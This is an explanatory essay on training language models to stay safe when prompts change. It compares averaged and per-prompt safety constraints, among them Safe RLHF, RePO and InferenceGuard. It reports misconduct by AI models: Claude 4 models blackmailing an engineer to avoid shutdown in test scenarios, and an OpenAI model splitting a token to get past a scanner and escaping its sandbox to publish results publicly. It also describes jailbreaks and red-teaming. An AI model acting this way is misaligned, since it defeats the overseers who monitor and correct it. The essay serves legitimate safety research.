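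The models gave unsafe advice in 26.4 percent of their first replies, 63.0 percent of their second and 53.1 percent of their third. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4 percent later turned unsafe, and the rate ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with two physicians on 94.3 percent of a sample. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so commercial products may behave differently. The follow-ups sound more innocent than the opening request, and that difference may matter more than their position in the conversation.

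Simple disagreement can have a similar effect. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers 18 chatbots and 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Failures to keep proper limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back on an answer.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that concerning behavior increased with the number of turns on average, but some conversations hardly changed and others recovered. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. Some models refused more often and others less often, so a developer cannot apply the same correction for length to every model.

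### Tasks with tools

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by searching the web, running code or sending a payment. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Each request came with an image, which the tools let the model label, zoom in on, read text from or run code on. Proprietary models failed to refuse 22.1 percent of the requests without tools and 26.3 percent with them. For open-weight models, the share rose from 40.7 to 47.7 percent. The failure rate rose for every model on all three sets of requests.

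The content of the tool results made little difference. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate was almost the same (34.2 versus 34.0 percent). They suggest that tool results make the harmful request less prominent, and repeating the request just before the final answer did reduce failures. They also found more failures after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that is already going to refuse will probably make fewer calls.

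An agent can also do harm without writing anything harmful. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matching requests for chat and for agents with tools that could, for instance, place a trade or change a student's grade. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to a forbidden action when it had tools, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest rate. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

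The two versions were worded slightly differently because the agent requests named particular tools. The five models were also open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the frontier. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut forbidden actions from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25 to 23 percent for Mistral 7B.

Anthropic traced one failure of this kind in a commercial model to its training mixture. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which was nearly all chat without tools. They then added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing training conversations, without changing the users' messages. The tools were of no use in these conversations, but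 the model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests. A fairly small change to the mixture can therefore help with tasks that are still missing from it.

### The same problem in simulated diabetes care

Expected-cost constraints are older than language models, and researchers in other fields have tested how well they hold up on new cases. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with diabetes. They used eight algorithms, all of which aimed for high reward while limiting expected cost. They trained each policy on a single patient in one-day episodes, then tested it without further training for seven days at a time on patients it had never treated.

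They measured the percentage of time blood glucose stayed within the recommended range and a risk index that rises when glucose is dangerously low or high. A policy should keep glucose in range more than 80 percent of the time and the risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
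| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, failed on both the training patient and new patients. The seven lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range, or two to three hours a day. PPO-Lag, which enforces its constraint with a multiplier much as Safe RLHF does, lost about 10 points.

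The size of this drop does not carry over to language models. Training on one patient is about as narrow as a training mixture can be, and the longer test gave errors more time to build up. The new patients also responded differently to the same dose, which is a bigger change than a new mixture of familiar cases. Still, the experiment shows several standard algorithms failing in the same way when the cases change. Kwon and colleagues partly repaired the policies with a filter that predicts the effect of each action and discourages risky ones. For PPO-Lag, the filter restored 4 to 14 points of time in range, depending on the type of diabetes.

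### Tests that a model can recognise

If a model can tell test prompts from real ones, it can behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere, so its average behavior on the tests is weak evidence about real use. Training on prompts that resemble a test can have the same result even if the model doesn't recognize the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to their tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The best version of this training cut misaligned behavior on the tests from 22 percent to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more data, but this kind of training did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas worked as well on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better in a broader assessment. After making progress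 on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored new simulated deployments and again found concerning behavior.

### How Safe RLHF updated its prompts

Each of these gaps is a difference between training prompts and deployment prompts, so a developer could try to close it by changing the training mixture. If the training and deployment mixtures were identical, every density ratio would be 1, and average harm would be the same in both. The possibility of matching them is the best argument for keeping an averaged constraint.

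Safe RLHF already worked partly in this way. Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds and, before each one, adjusted the mix of four kinds of prompts: those unrelated to safety, safety-related ones that the model already handled well, safety-related ones that it did not, and prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. The first round relied mainly on public datasets. Before the second and third, researchers attacked the latest model, studied the attacks that worked, and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data did not cover.

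Some of these attacks asked the model to play a role, and others asked it to explain the advantages of something harmful. One early model would not judge officials by race when asked directly, but could do so when asked for a Python program. In each round, the researchers also collected three to six new responses to each prompt, had people label them, and retrained the reward and cost models before training the policy again.

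Without new prompts, the multiplier could fall as the model learned to handle the old ones safely. Adding prompts on which the model still fails raises the average cost again, so training keeps pushing the policy toward safer responses. Keeping some of the solved prompts is also sensible, since a network can lose behavior it learned earlier when it trains on new prompts.

Dai and colleagues credit red-teaming with making the later models safer, but they also changed the cost limit and other settings between rounds, so it is unclear how much red-teaming contributed. They trained only on single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work, so the three rounds of new prompts did not cover the long conversations in which later models had trouble.

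### Training against a model that writes prompts

Human red-teamers are slow, so a developer can train a second language model to write the attacks. The attacker writes a prompt, the policy responds, and the cost model scores the response. A high cost counts as a reward for the attacker. Training alternates between making the attacker better at finding failures and making the policy safer on the prompts the attacker finds.

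With no other goal, the attacker would soon write variations of one successful prompt. A KL penalty can prevent this by keeping its prompts close to an existing pool. Let $p(x)$ be a prompt's share of that pool, $c(x)$ the policy's harm rate, and $\gamma$ the weight of the penalty. The ideal attacker then writes prompts with probabilities

$$a(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c(x)}{\gamma}\right).$$

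The attacker's prompt distribution has the same form as the best policy in the earlier sections, with harm in place of reward. In the example with three kinds of prompts, disguised harmful prompts make up 1 percent of the pool and have a harm rate of 40 percent. With $\gamma=0.1$, they make up 35 percent of the attacker's prompts. If the policy learns to handle them as well as plainly harmful requests, which have a harm rate of 2 percent, their share falls to about 1.2 percent, and the attacker shifts to prompts that still cause harm.

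The attacker can find only failures that it can write prompts for and that the cost model recognises. It also finds prompts on which the cost model wrongly detects harm, and training on those makes the policy refuse too much. An attacker that writes single messages would never produce a conversation in which someone reveals their distress over 21 turns. Because the attacker's prompts do not represent ordinary use, low average harm on them is closer to a worst-case result than to an estimate of harm in deployment.

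### Sampling real conversations

A developer can learn what people ask by sampling conversations from the live service. A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate of average harm, but it easily misses rare problems. If one conversation in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

Targeted sampling helps reviewers find rare dangerous conversations. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous, and an automatic filter flags 10,000, including 90 of the dangerous ones. If reviewers read 5,000 random conversations from the flagged group and 5,000 from the rest, they will see about 45 dangerous ones, compared with about one if they drew all 10,000 at random from the whole day. To estimate the overall average, the developer corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each flagged conversation twice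 and each of the others 198 times. But the reviewers will probably see none of the ten dangerous conversations that the filter missed. The estimate also leaves out any users who can and do keep their data out of the sample.

The filter has to look at whole conversations, since minor signs may be worrying only in combination. The same is true of agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, the model split the token into pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to follow the whole sequence of actions, and that tests should match the prompts and task lengths of real deployment.

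Harmful requests are rare on most services, so a training mixture that matches real use would contain few of them. A limit on average harm does little to restrict the responses to such rare prompts. If harmful requests make up 1 percent of the mixture, the developer would have to limit average harm to 0.01 percent to hold compliance with them to 1 percent. Training therefore needs a much larger share of harmful requests than users send, though a realistic mixture is still good for measuring average harm.

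### What continual training can guarantee

A developer who keeps retraining on new prompts does not have to predict how use will change. Paul Christiano formalizes this argument in *Low stakes alignment*. He asks how much worse a model does over a long series of decisions than an aligned model, which makes the decisions its overseers would want.

Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the model gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes every decision after that. Write $y_t$ for the model's actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned model's output. After the model has given $y_t$, the expected value is the same as that of starting the next step with an aligned decision, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. When the losses are added up, the terms in between cancel:

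$$U_0(y_0^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The total loss is therefore the sum of the losses on decisions the model faced, and the original training mixture does not appear in it. Results from online learning, the theory of models that learn while in use, limit how fast this sum can grow. If one decision can do at most $\rho$ damage and retraining lags $k$ decisions behind, the goal is a total loss of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ decisions. The average loss per decision would then be of order $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero as the model stays in use.

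Unlike the bounds based on density ratios, this one allows for prompts that never appeared in training. The model may do badly on these prompts at first, but it learns from them, and the early losses become a small part of a long record.

The delay greatly weakens the bound. If the constant in the bound is 1, a model that learns after every decision has an average loss of at most 0.1 percent of $\rho$ after a million decisions. With a delay of 100 decisions, the bound rises to 10 percent, and bringing it back to 0.1 percent would take 10 billion decisions. A large service handles far more than 100 conversations between updates.

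The argument also needs a correct measure of harm. Christiano assumes one for the proof and regards finding it as the main unsolved problem. In practice, a model that scores harm may be least accurate on the new prompts that matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2026 test of hate-speech detection in which accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. If the scoring model misses harm in Tagalog, adding more Tagalog prompts to training will not correct the policy.

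The mathematical guarantee covers only convex losses, which have no misleading low points where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not meet this condition. Christiano expects a similar guarantee to hold for them when they are compared with the best model that training could find, but he offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof.

### When a single failure is too costly

The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano calls a situation "low-stakes" when any small number of decisions matters very little. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources. He presents low-stakes alignment as a simpler problem to solve first, and does not claim the world meets the condition.

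Many everyday failures, such as clumsy advice or refusing a harmless question, do little harm before the developer can collect examples and improve the next version. But one wrong answer about a serious infection, or one bad reply to a suicidal person, may do permanent damage. Families have sued several AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to deaths. If they are right, improving the model's average behavior later cannot undo that harm.

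Even a modest increase in the harm rate can cause many failures before a developer corrects it. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If adding tools raises the failure rate on harmful requests by 4.2 percentage points, as it did for the proprietary models in Takehi and colleagues' tests, there will be 42 more failures a day, or 1,260 more if the next update is 30 days away. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the worst of those failures are, which can't be determined from the average. Attackers make the problem worse because they can search for another weakness as soon as the developer fixes the last one.

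A developer can also lower the stakes by limiting access and adding a monitor that can intervene, which reduces both the damage from one decision and the time before someone corrects it. OpenAI had released its long-running model only for limited internal use when it found that the model behaved in ways its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model, and added a monitor that can stop a session. When OpenAI tried the new safeguards on a small set of the earlier situations, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

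One of the incidents shows how quickly it can become too late to correct a mistake. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it. The results were a harmless discovery, a faster way to train a small language model. If they had been dangerous, retraining the model would not have made them secret again.

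## What does a constraint on every prompt add?

An expected-cost constraint can fail on a new mixture of prompts because it lets safe prompts offset unsafe ones. A developer can prevent this offsetting by setting a separate limit for each prompt. How much protection this gives depends on what the limit applies to and how closely a real training method can enforce it.

### Three strengths of constraint

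Let $S$ be the set of prompts that the developer wants to cover. A per-prompt constraint caps the mean cost of the responses to each of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]\le\tau \quad\text{for every } x\in S.$$

One prompt can then no longer offset another, but safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt still can.

A developer can instead cap the harm rate on each prompt at some small probability $\delta$, which rules out this offsetting too. With a cap of 1 percent, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times could still have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful response.

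The per-response constraint is the strictest, requiring $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt in $S$ and every response the policy can give. A policy that meets it has a harm rate of zero according to the cost model and a mean cost at or below zero on every prompt. Language models can only come close to meeting this constraint without a filter.

Limits on each prompt also take many more responses to check than a limit on the average. A developer needs about 300 responses to a prompt, none of them harmful, to show with 95 percent confidence that its harm rate is below 1 percent. Showing this for 1,000 prompts at once takes nearly 1,000 harmless responses to each, or about a million in total. Only 300 harmless responses are needed to show it for the average over the whole mixture.

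### Why the mixture stops mattering

Write $c(x)$ for the mean cost or the harm rate on prompt $x$, and suppose it is at most $\tau$ for every prompt in $S$. Then for any mixture $q$ of those prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c(x)]=\sum_{x\in S}q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\sum_{x\in S}q(x)\,\tau=\tau.$$

The proof uses only the fact that the shares $q(x)$ add up to one, so it requires no limit on the density ratio and works for signed scores as well as harm rates.

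Conversely, a policy that meets the limit on every mixture must meet it on every prompt, because one possible mixture is a single prompt sent repeatedly. No weaker condition gives the same guarantee, so the developer needs the per-prompt constraint if an attacker can send any prompt in $S$ as often as they like.

The earlier policy, with harm rates of 0.1, 2 and 40 percent on three kinds of prompts, would fail a 1 percent limit on each prompt. If the developer reduced the two higher rates to 1 percent, the training average would be 0.19 percent, and the average over any other mixture of the three kinds would be at most 1 percent.

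The limit has to apply to each individual prompt, because a limit on each kind of prompt would still only constrain an average, which can rise when users switch tricks within that kind. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompts outside $S$.

### One multiplier for each prompt

With an expected-cost constraint, the training mixture affects the ideal policy through a single multiplier. A separate constraint for each prompt needs a separate multiplier $\lambda(x)$, and the training objective becomes

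$$\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\lambda(x)\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]-\tau\big)\Big].$$

The sum now splits completely into one problem per prompt. The best policy has the same form as before, with $\lambda(x)$ in place of $\lambda$, and the right multiplier minimises a function that involves only this prompt,

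$$g_x(\lambda)=\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)+\lambda\tau.$$

The results that Chittepu and colleagues proved for the whole mixture also hold for a single prompt, so $\lambda(x)$ rises only as far as that prompt requires. The share $\mathcal{D}(x)$ drops out, so a prompt's frequency in the mixture does not affect the ideal answer, as long as it is above zero.

In the earlier worked example, the reward was 2 for complying with a harmful prompt and 0 for refusing. The table compares a 10 percent limit on the average harm rate with a 10 percent limit on each prompt's harm rate.

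| Harmful share of the mixture | Average limit: λ | Average limit: compliance on harmful prompts | Per-prompt limit: λ(x) on harmful prompts | Per-prompt limit: compliance on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 10% | 4.2 | 10% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 20% | 4.2 | 10% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 50% | 4.2 | 10% |
| 5% | 0 | 88% | 4.2 | 10% |

The multiplier also rises with the reward for complying. If an attacker finds a prompt on which complying has a reward of 5 instead of 2, $\lambda(x)$ rises to 7.2 and compliance stays at 10 percent.

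A per-prompt constraint can lower the average reward. Every policy that meets the limit on each prompt also meets it on average, so the developer chooses from a smaller set of policies. In this example, the only reward lost is what the policy earned by complying with harmful requests. A per-prompt constraint may also be impossible to meet. If none of the reference model's responses to some prompt score below the limit, $\lambda(x)$ grows without bound, whereas an average constraint could still be met if responses to other prompts scored low enough.

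Training a separate multiplier for each prompt is also impractical when there are many prompts. Pandit and colleagues call tuning the multiplier to individual prompts "tedious". One way to avoid this is to change the cost so that a single multiplier works for all prompts.

### How RePO penalises unsafe responses

Peng and colleagues, who named safety compensation, designed rectified policy optimization (RePO) to approach the per-response constraint. RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, $\{c\}^+=\max(c,0)$. Unsafe responses keep their original cost, while the cost of every safe response becomes zero, however negative it was.

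Since $\{c\}^+$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if the policy gives no unsafe response at all. A constraint on this particular average is therefore equivalent to the per-response constraint. Peng and colleagues' main theorem states that the strictly constrained problem is the same as

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\{c(x,y)\}^+\big]\Big].$$

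The proof considers two cases. If the policy ever gives an unsafe response, the last average is positive and the whole expression grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases, so minimising it rules out that policy. If the policy never gives an unsafe response, the last term is zero and only reward and the KL penalty remain.

This looks like the Lagrangian of Safe RLHF, but $\lambda$ has a different role. Lagrangian methods swap the order of the minimum and the maximum to search for the best multiplier. The usual justification for the swap is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with strict inequality. No policy can do so here, because an average of positive parts is never below zero, so a finite optimal multiplier may not exist. In the worked example, the odds of complying with a harmful prompt are $e^{2-\lambda}$ to 1, which shrink as $\lambda$ grows but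 never reach zero.

For this reason Peng and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a penalty weight that can only go up. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The algorithm sorts the responses into a safe group, with costs at or below zero, and an unsafe group.
3. For the safe group, it aims only for higher reward, with the usual KL penalty.
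4. For the unsafe group, it aims for higher reward and lower cost, in the combination $(L_r-\lambda L_c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $L_r$ and $L_c$ are the training objectives for reward and cost.
5. It adds the two groups together, updates the policy, and raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a fixed cap.

The sorting in step 2 is necessary because the reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the advantage rather than the cost itself. The advantage measures how much better or worse a choice turned out than the policy's usual result. An unsafe response can be better than usual when most responses are worse, so taking the positive part of the advantage would leave some unsafe responses unpenalized.

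For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 1 or above, capped it at 15 and used a step size of 0.1. Suppose a third of the responses in a batch are unsafe, and their average cost is 5. Counting safe responses as zero, the average over the batch is about 1.7, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.17. Under Safe RLHF, enough very safe responses in the same batch would have lowered $\lambda$.

RePO also removes the incentive to be needlessly cautious. In the earlier example, the useful answer and the lecture are both safe, so RePO sets both costs to zero. The ideal policy then gives the lecture 27 percent of the time at every value of $\lambda$.

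### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues trained two models with RePO and tested them on held-out prompts. The February 2025 version of the paper gives these shares of safe responses:

| Starting model | Cost model, before | Cost model, after RePO | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 43.99% | 96.08% | 23.74% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41.59% | 91.46% | 21.98% | 68.60% |

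The cost model classified less than half as many responses as unsafe after RePO training as after Safe RLHF, for both Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. RePO also raised the mean reward slightly above the starting model's, by 1.01 points for Alpaca-7B and 0.16 for Llama3.2-3B, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it for both. GPT-4o preferred the RePO version of Alpaca-7B to the original in 68 percent of comparisons and the original in 8 percent.

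As in the tests of the other methods, GPT-4o also judged responses to four less familiar sets of prompts, which the cost model did not score. The drop from 96 to 72 percent therefore reflects both a different judge and harder prompts. More than a quarter of the responses in the second test were still unsafe.

The positive part probably helped, because RePO's improvement over Safe RLHF was large and appeared on both models. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the positive part alone, since that is the main difference between the algorithms, but there were other differences. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B came from a separate project, and for Llama3.2-3B, RePO used a policy learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's.

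### A finite penalty leaves some harm behind

The equivalence theorem allows $\lambda$ to grow without limit, but in practice it stops at the cap. With a finite weight, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,\{c(x,y)\}^+}{\beta}\right),$$

which gives every response a positive probability if the reference model does. The average of the positive costs therefore stays above zero.

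How many unsafe responses remain depends on how unsafe the cost model rates them. At the cap of 15, a compliant answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of +1 loses 15 points, and in the worked example the policy would give it about once in 440,000 attempts. If the same answer had a cost of only +0.1, the penalty would be 1.5 points. Complying would still score half a point more than refusing, and the policy would comply 62 percent of the time. A finite penalty removes responses rated clearly unsafe but may leave many rated slightly unsafe.

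This idealised policy does not depend on the mixture once $\lambda$ has reached its cap, because each prompt is again a separate problem. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so prompts that are common in training have more influence on it. The mixture also affects how fast $\lambda$ rises. If unsafe responses are rare in the training batches, the average positive cost is small, and training may end long before $\lambda$ reaches its cap.

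The remaining unsafe responses can still be concentrated in a few prompts. According to the cost model, 3.92 percent of the RePO responses from Alpaca-7B were unsafe. If the policy had a harm rate of about 4 percent on every test prompt, changing the mixture of those prompts would not change the overall rate. But if it always failed on 4 percent of the prompts and never on the rest, a user who sent only the prompts it failed on would get an unsafe response every time. Peng and colleagues generated one response per prompt, so their figure fits both cases.

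Even here, RePO has one advantage over a limit on the average signed score. Positive costs cannot cancel each other out, so the bounds based on density ratios apply to them. If the average positive cost is 0.05 in training and no prompt becomes more than 50 times as common in deployment, the average positive cost in deployment is at most 2.5. That bound is loose, but a limit on the average signed score doesn't provide one.

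### The positive part of the average

The CS-RLHF method of Pandit and colleagues, which did well on jailbreak prompts, also uses a positive part, but in a different place. With $J_R$ for the average reward, $J_C$ for the average cost minus the limit, and a fixed weight $\lambda$, it maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(J_C,\,0).$$

The penalty switches on or off for the whole mixture at once, whereas in RePO the same switch operates separately for each response.

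CS-RLHF's cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the responses to two equally common prompts score 0.05 and 0.85. The average is 0.45, so CS-RLHF applies no penalty, and its objective therefore permits safety compensation. With the same limit, RePO's approach would penalise the second response for exceeding the limit by 0.35. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the penalties on individual responses is always at least as large as the penalty on the average score.

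Pandit and colleagues chose this deliberately. They write that enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". The concern is reasonable for a literal worst case, because if training always followed the highest-cost response, one odd response or one mistake by the cost model could determine the whole update. It applies less convincingly to RePO, which averages over all the unsafe responses in a batch, so no single one controls the result. The experiments they describe compare CS-RLHF with methods that limit expected cost, and do not show which objective works better.

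Their theorem concerns the average cost. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for the penalised objective has an average cost at most $\epsilon$ above the limit, and a reward at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit. (The proof assumes that the latter reward is not negative; otherwise, the same argument needs a $\lambda$ twice as large.) With rewards of up to 10, a $\lambda$ of 30 guarantees only that the average cost is at most 0.33 above the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, this $\lambda$ was more than strong enough. All the responses in that test were safe according to the cost model, but many borderline answers became much less helpful.

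### Choosing among several answers

A developer can also enforce a limit after training, while the model is answering. The prompt is known by then, so the method can apply the limit to it without knowing how common that prompt is.

The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ responses and a scoring rule picks one. Pandit and colleagues developed a version for CS-RLHF that picks the response with the highest value of

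$$r(x,y_i)-\lambda\,\max\big(c(x,y_i)-d,\;0\big),$$

where $d$ is the limit. Here they do take the positive part for each response, because the average over all possible responses is impractical to estimate while the model is answering. They use one fixed $\lambda$ for every prompt. If at least one of the $N$ candidates is within the limit and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the chosen response is at most $\epsilon$ above it. With ten candidates, they report more than 90 percent safe responses, compared with 60 percent for Safe RLHF.

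The guarantee depends on finding a safe candidate. On a prompt with a harm rate of 40 percent, all ten candidates are harmful about once in 10,000 attempts. At a harm rate of 90 percent, this happens 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it happens 90 percent of the time. Best-of-N therefore helps least on the prompts most useful to an attacker, unless the system can refuse when no candidate passes. It also depends on the cost model's scores being accurate.

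The inference-time method of Chittepu and colleagues also works with best-of-N, but it takes a single $\lambda$ from a calibration set, so it still depends on a mixture of prompts. A developer could instead apply the same calculation to several sampled responses to the current prompt to estimate $\lambda(x)$. One part of their error bound shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows, and another shrinks as the number of responses per prompt grows. A per-prompt version would avoid the first kind of error, but it would need many responses to each prompt to keep the second small.

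### A new multiplier at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that sets its multiplier based on the current prompt and the response so far. It is designed to make the response as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harmlessness score above a threshold. Before each token, SITAlign samples ten candidates and has a baseline model complete the text after each one to estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be. It then calculates the multiplier from these estimates and uses it to adjust the candidates' probabilities.

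Finding the exact multiplier at every token would take too long, so SITAlign replaces the function it has to minimise with a quadratic approximation. For one cost constraint, fitting a parabola to $g_x$ at $\lambda=0$ gives

$$\lambda(x)\approx\max\left(0,\;\beta\,\frac{\bar c_0(x)-\tau}{\mathrm{Var}_0(x)}\right),$$

where $\bar c_0(x)$ and $\mathrm{Var}_0(x)$ are the mean and variance of the cost on this prompt without a penalty. The worked example shows how far off such an approximation can be. With costs of +1 and −1 and a limit of 0, it gives a multiplier of 1.8 where 1 would do, and compliance with the harmful prompt falls to 16 percent instead of 50. If complying had no reward advantage and the limit were −0.9, the approximation would give 0.9 instead of 1.5. The policy would then comply 14 percent of the time instead of 5, and break the limit.

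SITAlign's theory bounds how far the method falls short of the best combined value of reward and constraints. It does not prove that the response to each prompt meets the threshold. The constraint also applies to an expected score, so good continuations can offset bad ones.

The threshold still depends partly on a set of prompts, because the developers chose it by scoring responses to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses scoring −12 or higher harmless, but the same score may mean something different on other kinds of prompt. Their main test also reports averages. On their measure, SITAlign was 22.3 percent more helpful than an earlier method that maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while its harmlessness matched or beat the baseline in half of the comparisons. These results do not show how many individual prompts it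 met the threshold on.

### Spending a safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, do not use a multiplier. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and subtracts a harm score for each piece of text as the model writes it. They assume that these scores are never negative, so safe sentences cannot restore the budget that a harmful one used up. If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty.

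They prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected penalty, its responses stay within the budget with probability one. The reasoning resembles Peng and colleagues' proof, in that any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. The guarantee therefore applies to individual responses on each prompt for which such a policy exists, no matter how often people send that prompt.

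InferenceGuard only approximates this best policy. It writes several continuations at a time, keeps the most promising ones and repeats until the response is complete. It also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. If it can query the cost model on unfinished text, it uses those scores. Otherwise it uses a critic, a small network that predicts from the language model's internal state whether the finished response will stay within the budget. When none of the continuations looks safe, InferenceGuard generates new ones and blocks the model from choosing the same tokens in the same places.

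On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, 91.04 percent of responses from Alpaca-7B stayed within a budget of 10, as did all the responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through safety training. The practical search fell short of the theorem on the other 9 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses. A limited search may not find a safe continuation when the starting model rarely writes anything safe. Peng and colleagues counted a response as safe only if its cost was at or below zero, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

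Ji and colleagues also tested several decoding methods that subtract a multiple of the cost. Some had a reasonable average cost, but all failed the safety constraint and were too cautious on answers that were already safe. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in training.

The critic brings back some dependence on the training prompts. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses to each prompt in the PKU-SafeRLHF training set, so its predictions may be worse on other kinds of prompts. They left jailbreak prompts to future work, including whether their guarantees still hold for them.

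## Where do constraints on every prompt stop protecting?

A per-prompt constraint protects against any new mixture of the prompts it covers. In practice it covers only a finite list of training prompts, and whether a response passes depends on a learned cost model. Some prompts may have no useful answer that meets the limit. Several papers argue that no language model can be safe on every prompt a person could write.

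### Passing in training and failing on new examples

A large network can get every training example right without learning a rule that works on new ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this with image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divided each dataset into groups, such as photographs of water birds on land, and trained a network to lower its loss on the group where that loss was highest. A limit on the worst group's loss also limits the loss on every mixture of the groups, so this training has much the same aim as a per-prompt constraint.

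| Task | Worst group, training accuracy | All groups, test accuracy | Worst group, test accuracy | Worst group, test accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 100.0% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 99.0% | 82.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

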